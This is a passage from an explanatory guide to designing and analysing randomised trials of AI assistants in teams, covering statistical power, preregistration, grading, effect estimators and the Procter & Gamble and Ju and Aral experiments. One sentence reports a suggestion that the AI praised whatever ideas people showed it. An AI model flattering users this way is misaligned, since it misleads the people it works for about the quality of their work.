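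Adding teams helps much more than adding people to each team. If the company doubled the size of its teams to 16 people, the design effect would rise to 4, and 1,600 people would count as 400. The same 1,600 people in 200 teams of eight would count as 667. With an ICC of 0.2, a team can't count as more than five people, however large it is.

### How small a lift can the trial detect?

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will find a significant result if the effect is real and has a certain size. Researchers usually plan for 80%. With n teams in each arm, the smallest lift that a trial can detect with that power is about

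2.8 × √(2/n) SD

The square root is the standard error, measured in standard deviations of the team results. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true lift were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time by chance. The true lift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time.

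With 50 teams per arm, the smallest lift a trial can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/50) = 0.56 SD, or 8.4 cases a day. The company's trial found a lift of 6, but if that is the true lift, the trial had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. If the true lift were 3, the chance would be about 17%, and the estimate would have to be nearly twice the true lift to be statistically significant. Small trials therefore tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

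The easiest way to make the trial more sensitive is to adjust for each team's results from before it began. If last quarter's score has a correlation of 0.7 with the score during the trial, the adjustment removes 0.7² = 49% of the variance. This multiplies the smallest detectable lift by √(1 − 0.49), reducing it from 0.56 to about 0.40 SD, or 6 cases. Without the adjustment, the company would need almost twice as many teams to detect a lift that small.

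Assigning whole offices, by contrast, makes a lift harder to detect. The design effect applies again, but m is now the number of teams in each office. With five teams per office and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the smallest detectable lift from 0.56 to about 0.66 SD. The true figure would be slightly higher, because the formula underestimates it when there are only ten offices per arm.

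That loss may be worth accepting. In the spillover example, assigning teams would give an expected estimate of 3 with a standard error of 3, while assigning offices would give 5 with a standard error of about 3.5. Although the office trial has fewer independent units, its expected estimate is closer to the assistant's true effect, and it is more likely to detect that effect.

Even thousands of participants may not give a precise estimate when output varies a lot from person to person. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three trials of AI coding assistance, with 4,867 developers in total. The estimated increase in productivity was 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Each trial's estimate was too noisy to be very informative by itself.

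### Choosing the analysis in advance

These power calculations assume that the company tests one outcome, once. But it will also have data on speed, customer ratings, repeat complaints and staff turnover, and it can break each down by office or experience. If the assistant had no effect, 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result.

*Preregistration* limits this problem. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public plan that states their hypotheses, sample size, main outcome and analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming a single primary outcome, or a combination of outcomes with fixed weights, and reporting every departure from the plan.

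The result can depend on which outcome is measured. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, teams that got the AI only after the brainstorming stage submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but experts didn't rate those proposals detectably higher on average. Adding as little as 0.1 points to a team's score for each proposal changed the conclusion in favour of late access. Both scoring methods are defensible, so it matters that the researchers had to choose one before they saw the data.

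Unlike preregistration, registering a trial late can't show that the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the results, though it still tells people that the trial exists. The registry entry for *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), for example, dates from October 2024, whereas the companies introduced the coding assistant in 2022 and 2023, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*.

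Researchers who test several things can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false positives among their significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank (with a small adjustment to keep them in order). Huang and colleagues corrected eight comparisons this way. Getting the AI during brainstorming instead of afterwards raised creativity ratings by 0.62 SD, with a p-value of 0.018. This p-value ranked third, so the corrected value is 0.018 × 8/3 = 0.048, still just below 0.05.

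*Attrition*, the loss of participants during a trial, can undo the benefits of random assignment. If the five weakest human-only teams, which average 95 cases a day, drop out of the company's trial, the other 45 average 122.8. The apparent lift then falls from 6 to 3.2, even though the AI works as well as before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a similar case, in which struggling control participants leave, as inflating the AI's effect. This is wrong, because their departure makes the control group stronger and the AI's effect look smaller.

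The number of dropouts matters less than whether they differ between arms. Huang and colleagues lost two of their 150 teams to technical failures, which is unlikely to have changed the results much. In the Microsoft part of their study, Cui and colleagues removed 16 of 1,538 developers for switching organisations. That 1% of the sample could hardly explain a large effect, even if the coding assistant influenced who moved. To guard against uneven dropout, the support company can easily keep counting a team's cases after it stops filling in surveys, and keep the team in its assigned arm.

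### Should the threshold be 0.005?

Most of the advice in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is standard practice in other fields. The paper has five principles and 33 guidelines for applying them. The first four principles are construct validity, internal validity, external validity and *statistical conclusion validity*, which is whether the numbers support the claimed effect. The fifth is that other people should be able to inspect, verify and repeat the work. This 2026 workshop paper is meant as a starting point for standards, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

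The guidelines' proposal to use a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI is more debatable. The argument for it is that too many published findings are wrong. The guidelines cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data, and that the effects in the new tests are typically less than half as large as those first reported.

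A stricter threshold misses more real effects, though. Imagine 300 trials of different AI tools, each with 80% power at the 0.05 level, and suppose that 100 of the tools work and 200 do nothing. At 0.05, the trials detect 80 of the useful tools and produce 10 false positives. At 0.005, they produce only one false positive, but power falls to about 50%, so they detect only 50 useful tools. The stricter threshold therefore prevents nine false positives but misses 30 more real effects. If only 30 of the 300 tools worked, it would prevent about 12 false positives and miss nine more real effects, which looks like a better trade-off. The right threshold depends partly on how often AI tools work and on which mistake does more harm.

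Larger trials would solve the problem, but many organisations can't run them. Testing at the 0.005 level instead of 0.05 raises the multiplier in the power formula from 2.8 to about 3.65, so with 50 teams per arm, the smallest detectable lift rises from 0.56 to 0.73 SD, or 11 cases a day. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD without better information. Detecting 0.4 SD takes about 98 teams per arm at the 0.05 level and 167 at the 0.005 level. The support company has 100 teams in total, which is too few, and at least half of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed were also too small.

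The guidelines warn against small samples using the example of a trial with 30 people per arm, which they say has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4 SD. That is true at their own significance threshold, where power is about 10%. At the usual threshold of 0.05, power is about 34%, which is still poor, but much of the shortfall in their example comes from using a stricter threshold.

In small trials, a strict threshold also makes significant results overstate the lift by more. If the true lift is 0.4 SD and there are 50 teams per arm, an estimate has to reach 0.56 SD to be significant at 0.005, so every result that passes overstates the lift by at least 40%. In trials of dangerous uses, false negatives may be more serious than false positives. If a developer tests whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack and finds a lift with a p-value of 0.02, it shouldn't be reassured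 because the result missed the 0.005 threshold.

The guidelines allow for some of this. They favor graded descriptions of evidence over a pass-or-fail verdict, and they accept looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Small trials don't qualify for the second exception. It seems more sensible to use 0.005 as the standard for calling evidence strong than as a condition for acting on it. By that standard, Huang and colleagues have strong evidence that AI during brainstorming beats no AI (p = 0.002 before correction) but only suggestive evidence that its timing matters.

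The support company's result (p = 0.048) is also only suggestive. If the company repeated the trial with another 100 teams and again found a lift of 6 cases, the standard error for the two trials together would be about 2.1 cases and the combined p-value about 0.005.

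## How is the lift turned into a number?

The support company has judged its teams by the number of cases they close per day, which is easy to count. A fuller test would record how fast a team works, how much it produces, how good the work is, what it costs, and how many errors are found later.

These measures can give conflicting results. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people wrote programs with and without a language model.

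The AI-assisted programs were more likely to run, but they were longer and scored lower on a maintainability index (76.1, compared with 86.0 for the unassisted programs). AI assistance would therefore benefit a firm that needs a program for one afternoon, but might hurt one that has to maintain it for ten years.

Measuring several outcomes also helps to interpret a disappointing result. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an industrial test in which developers with an AI agent did not complete more tasks, finish them sooner or produce solutions that worked better. If the researchers had recorded only time, a reader might have thought the developers were using it to do better work.

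When the job is to find errors, the main outcome can be how well people find them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people checked software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do, for defects. Support from a language model made them worse at detecting defects and saved no time. For some work, researchers can measure the market's response, for example by counting clicks on real advertisements.

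### Why speed and quality belong together

Suppose the support company follows up every case for 30 days and counts how many customers come back with the same problem.

| | Human-only teams | Hybrid teams |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed per day | 120 | 126 |
| Share reopened within 30 days | 8% | 15% |
| Cases closed for good, per day | 110.4 | 107.1 |

The hybrid teams are faster, but they solve 3.3 fewer cases per day. Their advantage disappears once more than about 12.4% of their cases are reopened. The table also overstates their performance because it leaves out the time spent on reopened cases.

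The company has to follow up every case for the same length of time. If it stops counting errors on the last day of the trial, it will miss most of the errors in the final week's work. It should also send each reopened case back to the team that closed it. If reopened cases go to whichever team is free, the human-only teams will spend part of their day correcting the hybrid teams' mistakes, and the assistant will look better than it is.

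Quality may also rise on one kind of work and fall on another, so the average lift depends on the mix of tasks. In a 2026 trial with 128 industrial knowledge workers, quality rose on two types of task and fell on a third. If the changes were +0.4, +0.3 and −0.6 SD (invented figures), the average lift would be about +0.03 SD in a trial with equal numbers of each task. In a department that spent half its time on the third type and a quarter on each of the others, quality would fall by about 0.13 SD. The company should therefore report each type separately, or weight the results by how often its own staff do each type.

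### Grading work that has no right answer

Researchers can count cases, but they need graders to judge a plan for reducing repeat complaints. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends *blind grading*, in which graders with no other role in the trial score the plans in random order, without names or other clues to who had AI. The graders use the same criteria for both arms, which the researchers fix before collecting any data.

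Graders may still recognise AI-assisted writing by its style, so researchers can check by asking them to guess which texts involved AI. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated plans for handling research data, some written by humans and some by AI models. Only three recognised the version by a GPT model as AI-written, while 14 correctly recognised the human version. Raters were much more satisfied with the GPT version than with the human one. Prejudice for or against AI is unlikely to explain this, since most of them thought a human had written the GPT version.

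Several graders should score each plan, because graders differ. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the article on the Procter & Gamble experiment, used 19 evaluators, who made 1,595 evaluations of 550 proposals. The harshest evaluator gave an average of 4.1 on a ten-point scale, and the most generous gave 7.0. If a generous grader receives mostly hybrid teams' work, the AI's effect will look larger than it is. Researchers can prevent this by giving every grader a similar share of each arm's work, or by comparing each score with that grader's own average.

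The ICC can measure agreement between graders as well as similarity between teammates. For graders, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum of 0.70. The Procter & Gamble evaluators' ICC was only 0.45, though they scored 0.66 on another index that gives partial credit for near-agreement.

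Averaging helps. If one grader's scores have an ICC of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.45 and three graders, this is 1.35/1.9, or about 0.71. So three mediocre graders can together meet a standard that none of them meets alone, provided they don't share a bias.

Disagreement between graders makes the measured lift less precise. It also shrinks the lift in SD units, because random grading errors widen the spread of scores. A true lift of 0.5 SD would appear as about 0.34 SD with one such grader and 0.42 SD with three. Two trials can therefore report different effects just because one used more graders.

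### When longer and smoother text wins marks

Blind grading doesn't remove a bias that all graders share. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores through superficial fluency or length. Suppose hybrid teams' complaint plans score 6 points higher and are 300 words longer, and graders unconsciously give a point for every extra 100 words. Length would then account for half of the lift.

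Comparing only plans of the same length, or adjusting for length statistically, could remove part of the AI's real benefit, because the AI may have made the plans longer by adding useful steps. A word limit for both arms is a better control. The company could also ask graders to check each plan for specific contents, such as the cause of the complaints, or wait to see which plans reduce complaints.

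The evidence suggests that polished writing doesn't always earn higher scores. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), having an AI reword people's product ideas did not raise the ideas' ratings. When *The Cybernetic Teammate* adjusted its results for the number of spelling and grammar problems in each proposal, the estimated gain for individuals with AI fell only from 0.37 to 0.36 SD. This suggests that fewer such errors explain little of the gain, but it does little to rule out an effect of length or a confident tone.

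Many researchers now use AI models as graders, which is cheap and lets them score everything, but the scores need to be checked against human ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers who had rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 1 meant the answer needed a complete rework, 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits, and 9 meant it was superior. Such a scale is useful to an employer because it reflects how much work an answer still needs. As the title suggests, a judge can rank answers well and still misuse the scale. Its scores might then correctly show that hybrid teams did better but misstate the size of the lift.

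AI judges can also miss an effect altogether. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, human experts' ratings revealed a disadvantage to getting AI only after brainstorming. A panel of ten leading language models missed this, though it did detect the benefit of having AI. The models agreed well with one another, so agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. A company that uses AI graders should have people grade a random sample from each arm and check whether both sets of grades show the same difference between arms.

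### One score for quality and cost

A manager with separate figures for quality and cost may want to combine them. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, propose doing this for each working session:

score = z(quality) − z(cost)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session with quality 1 SD above average and cost 2 SD above average scores −1.

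Imai and colleagues measure the user's effort by the amount of text exchanged, counted in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. A token the user writes counts as 1 and a token from the AI counts as 0.5, because reading is usually faster than writing. They applied the score to sessions in which people planned trips, analysed tables or summarised research with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to 42 sessions in which students analysed data and drew charts with GPT-5.1.

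The trip plans with the highest quality rating took between 854 and 60,324 tokens to produce, a roughly 70-fold difference that a measure of quality alone would miss. Longer exchanges went with better research summaries (correlation +0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so a long conversation can be a sign of careful work on one task and of confusion on another. Users' impressions were a poor guide to token use. Among people who made equally good charts, those who had exchanged more text were more confident in the result.

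None of this measures lift, because the study had no human-only arm. It also had no AI-only arm, so it can't give a synergy score. The support company could use the method in its trial with two changes. First, it would have to measure the time or money each team spends instead of tokens, since human-only teams exchange no tokens with an assistant. Second, it would have to calculate the averages and standard deviations over both arms together, because standardising each arm separately would make both average zero and hide any lift.

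The weights are harder to defend, because the formula treats 1 SD of quality as worth exactly 1 SD of cost, which would be true only by coincidence. Imai and colleagues tried other weights and found that their main conclusions held, but a company's decision to buy could still depend on the weights. If the company knows roughly what an hour of work and a reopened case cost, it would do better to use those prices.

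### Four ways to state one result

Suppose human-only teams take an average of 60 minutes to write a complaint plan and hybrid teams take an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 25 minutes and no difference in quality.

| Estimator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 40 − 60 | −20 minutes |
| Percentage change in time | (40 − 60)/60 | −33% |
| Log time ratio | ln(40/60) | −0.41 |
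| SD units | (40 − 60)/25 | −0.8 SD |

The absolute difference is the most useful for planning. If the company writes 3,000 plans a year, the assistant saves 1,000 hours. The percentage is easier to apply to an office where plans usually take longer, assuming the saving grows with the length of the task.

The *log time ratio* is the natural logarithm of the time taken with the assistant divided by the time taken without it. When log ratios are averaged, gains and losses of the same proportion cancel out. If the assistant halves the time for one task and doubles it for another, the percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25%. The log ratios are −0.69 and +0.69, which average zero. To turn a log ratio back into an ordinary one, the analyst raises e to that power. Here e^(−0.41) is about 0.67, so the hybrid teams take about two-thirds of the time. However, logs reduce the influence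 of very long tasks. This is a drawback for anyone who pays wages, because a few plans on which the assistant misleads a team for a whole day may cancel out the time saved on many others.

A difference can look larger or smaller in SD units than in the original units. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a difference of 0.094 points, which sounds negligible but equals 0.29 SD because the scores varied so little. The SD figure alone doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice. It also depends on who takes part. The same saving of 20 minutes would be 2 SD among teams whose times had a standard deviation of 10 minutes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sensibly recommends reporting the effect in both original and standardised units, with confidence intervals.

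"Faster" causes more confusion than any of these. The human-only teams write one plan per hour and the hybrid teams write one and a half, so the hybrid teams are 50% faster and take 33% less time per plan. If they took 50% less time, they would finish a plan in 30 minutes, or two per hour, which is 100% faster. In general, if time falls by a share p, speed rises by p/(1 − p).

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) repeats a well-known finding that developers with GitHub Copilot completed a task "55.8% faster". This could mean that they took 55.8% less time, which is a 126% increase in speed, or that their speed rose by 55.8%, which is only 36% less time. Reporting the two average times avoids this ambiguity.

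Percentages of percentages cause similar trouble, because accurate descriptions of the same result can sound very different. According to Harvard, 84.5% of management consultants without AI solved a business problem correctly, compared with 70.6% and 60% in two groups that used GPT-4. The average of the two GPT-4 groups is about 65%, which is 19 percentage points lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes the consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, but a fall from 84.5% to 65% is 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

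### Per team, per person, per hour or per dollar?

Whether AI appears to improve a team's performance can depend on whether output is divided by people, hours or dollars. Suppose a company compares three people without AI to two people with it. Each team member works 160 hours a month, and every hour of work costs $40. The pair's AI costs $3,000 a month, and a supervisor spends 40 hours checking its output. In a month, the three people write 30 plans and the pair writes 26 of equal quality.

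| Plans written | Three people without AI | Two people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Per team | 30 | 26 |
| Per team member | 10 | 13 |
| Per 100 hours, including checking | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Per $1,000 | 1.56 | 1.49 |

The human-only team does better per team and per dollar, and the hybrid team does better per member and per hour. A manager who needs as many plans as possible this month should compare output per team. One who can't find staff should compare output per member or per hour, and one with a fixed budget should compare output per dollar. The per-dollar result is the least stable because it depends on the price of AI. If the AI cost less than $2,240 a month, the hybrid team would do better per dollar too.

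The hours are easy to miscount. Leaving out the supervisor's time would raise the pair's output from 7.2 to 8.1 plans per 100 hours. The total hours should also include any time anyone spends on training, setting up the assistant and correcting its work later.

### Effects on the best and worst work

The average score can rise while the best plans get worse. Suppose human-only teams' plans average 58 points with a standard deviation of 15, hybrid teams' plans average 62 with a standard deviation of 10, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

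| | Human-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58 | 62 |
| Share of plans below 40 | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Share of plans above 85 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Expected best of 50 plans | 92 | 84 |

A company that puts every team's plan into practice should prefer the hybrid teams, which seldom produce a bad plan, but a company that collects 50 plans and uses only the best should prefer the human-only teams. A report on the trial could show this difference by giving the 10th and 90th percentile scores for each arm.

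The calculation for the best of 50 assumes that the plans are independent. Fifty teams that consult the same model may submit variations on a few ideas, and the best of these will tend to be worse than the best of 50 independent plans. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that language models produced high-quality product ideas, including many of the very best, but that the collection was less varied. It argues that this loss of variety matters most where success depends on the single best idea. Graders who score one proposal at a time can't detect the loss, so researchers have to measure similarity between proposals separately. However, *The Cybernetic Teammate* found that AI shifted the distribution of ideas upward at Procter & Gamble, so a higher average doesn't have to mean that the best ideas are worse.

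AI can also narrow or widen the gaps between people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, and the assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants studied a technical subject with traditional resources or a language model. Access to the model raised the average, but people who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or even did worse.

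These results are compatible because education and skill with AI are different. An assistant may close the gap between people with more and less education while opening one between people with more and less skill at using AI. In the study by Anand and Idan, neither prior knowledge nor grades predicted who gained, so an employer couldn't have used CVs to predict who would benefit.

Each team shows only one of its two potential outcomes, so even a full comparison of the two distributions doesn't show how many teams the assistant harmed. If the top tenth of plans score lower in the hybrid arm, the AI may have lowered the scores of the strongest teams, or it may have changed which teams rank highest.

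### When some teams don't use the AI

The calculations so far assume that every team followed its random assignment. In practice, some teams given the assistant ignore it, and some control teams find an AI tool of their own. Suppose 80% of the teams assigned to the AI use it, 20% of the control teams also use one, and the two assigned groups differ by 3 cases a day.

That difference of 3 is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the AI. It keeps the benefit of random assignment. Moving the non-users into the control group would reintroduce selection bias.

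To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide the teams into three kinds. Some 20% would use AI in either arm, since that is the share of control teams that did. Another 20% wouldn't use it in either arm. The remaining 60% are *compliers*, which use the AI only if the lottery assigns them to it. Assignment changes nothing for the first two kinds, so the compliers must account for the whole difference of 3 cases:

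effect on compliers = 3 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 5 cases per day

Nobody can identify individual compliers, because a team that used the AI after being assigned to it might have found an AI even without the assignment.

The division is valid only under five assumptions. The lottery must be fair, it must change how many teams use AI, and one team's assignment must not affect another team's results. There must be no teams that would use AI if assigned to the control group but not if assigned to AI. Finally, assignment must affect results only through use of the AI. A training workshop could easily violate this last assumption. If the workshop raised the output of every team assigned to AI by one case a day, including teams that never opened the assistant, only 2 of the 3 cases would come from using AI, and the effect on compliers would be 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

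Dividing by 0.6 increases both the estimated effect and its uncertainty. If the difference of 3 has a standard error of 3, the effect of 5 has a standard error of about 5. The larger estimate is therefore no stronger evidence that the assistant has any effect than the original difference was.

The result also depends on how "use" is defined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Suppose that 40% of the assigned teams and 5% of the control teams count as users by this standard. The formula would give 3/0.35, or 8.6 cases. That is too high if teams that used the assistant for half of their tasks also benefited, because the formula attributes their gains to the heavy users. A low threshold, such as any use at all, avoids this error.

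An earlier version of the Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues shows how much the two figures can differ. Workers who used the tool spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, while the intention-to-treat effect was 1.4 hours. Both figures come from the same experiment, so someone could quote either one to make the effect look larger or smaller. Their ratio implies that assigning workers the tool raised the share who used it by about 47 percentage points.

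For the support company, 3 cases is the right figure for deciding whether to buy the assistant and let teams use it as they please. It already accounts for teams that won't use the assistant, and for teams that would use another AI without the purchase, as long as they would also do so outside the trial. The 5-case figure is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on encouraging use, if the teams that respond to encouragement resemble those that responded to the lottery. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the intention-to-treat effect the main result and the effect on compliers a secondary check.

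Neither figure shows what would happen if the company made the assistant compulsory. That would also affect the 20% of teams that avoided it even when they had it, and the trial didn't measure how they perform with it. The assistant may help them, or they may have good reasons to avoid it. To find out, the company would have to run a trial in which the teams in one arm must use the assistant.

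## What have randomised experiments on teams found?

Few experiments have given an AI assistant to some teams but not to similar ones and had independent graders judge the work, though a company buying an assistant for its teams would most want to see this comparison. The best-known example, at Procter & Gamble (P&G), found a clear gain for individuals but an uncertain one for teams. Another large experiment replaced one member of a pair with an AI. Others varied how the AI behaved, or how teams had to use it.

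### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The final version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* appeared in *Organization Science* in June 2026, but the experiment ran from May to July 2024. P&G staff attended a one-day online workshop, where researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, like P&G's early-stage product teams. Participants worked on real problems from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, which experts rated from 1 to 10 without knowing which experimental group it came from.

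The final version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 791 people. An April 2025 working paper analysed 776, because it left out 15 who hadn't completed the surveys. The researchers didn't tell participants that other arms existed. They also judged the best proposals within each arm, so people without AI didn't compete for recognition against people who had it.

| Arm | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Average length | Share rated in the top 10% |
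|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.245 SD | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.373 SD | 886 words | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.392 SD | 925 words | 15.0% |

The three other arms all scored significantly higher than people working alone without AI. P&G's product developers already work in pairs, so the company would presumably care most about what the AI adds to a pair. The article's abstract doesn't include that comparison. Pairs with AI scored 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147 SD higher than pairs without it (p = 0.242). That p-value corresponds to an estimate 1.17 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.126 SD and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39 SD. The AI may therefore have made pairs slightly worse or helped them as much as it helped individuals.

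The trial was too small to reliably detect a lift of 0.147 SD. By the power formula given earlier, that would take about 725 teams per arm, and this trial had 115 and 126. At that size, the smallest lift it could reliably detect between pairs was about 0.36 SD. If the true lift was 0.147 SD, the chance of a significant result was about one in five.

Farach and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that the benefits of AI and of human teamwork can add up. If they had simply added up, pairs with AI would have scored 0.245 + 0.373 = 0.618 SD above people working alone without AI, instead of 0.392. The difference of −0.226 is the interaction, with a standard error of about 0.165 (calculated from those of the two lifts) and a confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.10. The best guess is that AI helped pairs less than individuals, but the data are also consistent with it helping them equally.

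*The Cybernetic Teammate* uses the same numbers to split individuals' gain from AI into two parts. About 40% of it (0.147/0.373) would be help that pairs also get, and the other 60% would come from the AI doing what a colleague otherwise does. This split is described as indicative. The interaction is uncertain enough that the second share could be anything from none of the gain to all of it.

The claim that one person with AI can match two people without it has better support. Individuals with AI scored 0.128 SD higher than pairs without it (confidence interval roughly −0.09 to 0.35), so they are unlikely to score lower than pairs by more than about 0.09 SD, or 2% of the average score. A company that had decided in advance to accept a loss of 0.1 SD could conclude that one person with AI was good enough for this task.

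That comparison is less reliable than those between AI and no AI, because attendance partly determined who worked alone. When one member of a pair didn't turn up, the researchers moved the other to an individual task. People who worked alone had been at P&G for about 12 years on average, compared with 10 for those in pairs, and 60% of them worked in R&D, compared with 50% of those in pairs. Adjusting for seniority, experience, gender and earlier use of AI reduces the lead of individuals with AI over pairs without it from 0.13 to 0.06 SD.

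### Why did the proposals with AI score higher?

Everyone in the trial attended a short refresher on P&G's methods. Participants in the AI arms also had an hour of training in how to prompt the tool and a document of recommended prompts, so the trial measured the combined effect of AI and training. Only 38% of those with AI used the recommended prompts, and the rest did just as well, which suggests that the prompts themselves mattered little. This comparison can't show whether the hour of training helped, because everyone with AI attended it.

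Proposals written with AI were also longer, averaging about 900 words compared with about 400 without it, and graders may reward length. Among participants without AI, the researchers found no relationship between a proposal's length and its rating, but this is only mildly reassuring because those proposals were so much shorter. Stronger evidence is that the five initial ideas were also better on average in the AI arms, before anyone had developed one into a full proposal.

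Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their submissions, while a smaller group kept none. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a clearly technical or a clearly commercial proposal, perhaps because one member dominated. This split was weaker among pairs with AI.

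Proposals written with AI were more similar to one another in meaning, which a company may not want. The gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas hardly changed. Both findings can be true because 50 teams can each produce a mix of good and bad ideas that is much like every other team's.

People with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% in the AI arms and 20% for picking at random. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people were less familiar with ideas they hadn't thought of themselves. Even so, the ideas people chose with AI were better on average. The difference between the two kinds of pairs in how often they picked their best idea is only about two standard errors, so it needs confirming. If it is real,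 a company might do well to use AI to generate ideas and have people discuss the choice without it.

The article also reports that pairs with AI were about three times as likely as individuals without AI to produce a proposal in the top 10% (15.0% compared with 5.8%). This is the experiment's best evidence for keeping two people on the task after they get AI, but it is limited. The increase is 5.5 percentage points over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) and 7.3 points over individuals with AI (p = 0.061), and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Exceptional proposals also weren't a main outcome in the preregistration, so the result should be tested again.

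Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more during the task among people with AI. Compared with individuals without AI, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations larger for pairs without AI, 0.46 larger for individuals with AI and 0.64 larger for pairs with AI. These employees had enrolled in a programme to learn about generative AI, so part of the gap might reflect disappointment among those who didn't get to use it. People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top 10%.

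It is unclear how far these results apply to established teams, because most of the pairs were strangers who worked together online for a day. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that teams gain more from AI when they are larger, have stronger relationships and have members with higher cognitive ability. If so, an established team of eight might gain more than P&G's pairs did. At P&G, AI may have most helped people who seldom developed products. It raised quality by about 0.31 SD in pairs where neither member regularly developed products, compared with 0.09 SD in the other pairs, but both estimates are very imprecise.

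### Replacing one person with an AI

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, instead tested the effect of replacing one member of a pair with an AI. In October 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly paired each with another participant or an AI agent. The final sample had 2,234 people. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report.

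The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. It could see the shared workspace and do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. The human pairs also had some AI, because both arms could generate images with DALL-E 3. The experiment therefore compared an AI colleague with a human one.

The main finding was that people paired with an AI produced 50% more ads per worker. The totals look rather different:

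| | Two people | One person and an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 493 | 1,258 | |
| Ads submitted | 3,758 | 7,266 | |
| Ads per pair | 7.62 | 5.78 | −24% |
| Ads per person | 3.85 | 5.78 | +50% |

(Ju and Aral count 976 people in the 493 human pairs, ten fewer than two each, which is why 3.85 isn't exactly half of 7.62.)

One person working with an AI made 24% fewer ads than two people working together, but with half the human labour. An employer with two workers could therefore expect about 11.6 ads in total by giving each of them an AI, compared with 7.6 if they worked as a pair.

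Ju and Aral can't say how many of the additional four ads were due to the AI, because nobody in the experiment worked alone without it. If one person working alone would have made 5.78 ads, the AI added nothing to output, and the whole difference per person came from the time that two people lose by consulting each other. If that person would have made 4, the AI added 1.78 ads, or about 45%. Ju and Aral acknowledge that this comparison is missing and point to other studies in which AI made individuals more productive, but those studies used other tasks.

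The rules may also have slowed the human pairs, because both members had to confirm each submission, whereas a person with an AI partner could submit alone. This is realistic for firms where two colleagues must agree, but a company could avoid any delay from joint approval by changing its rules instead of buying an AI.

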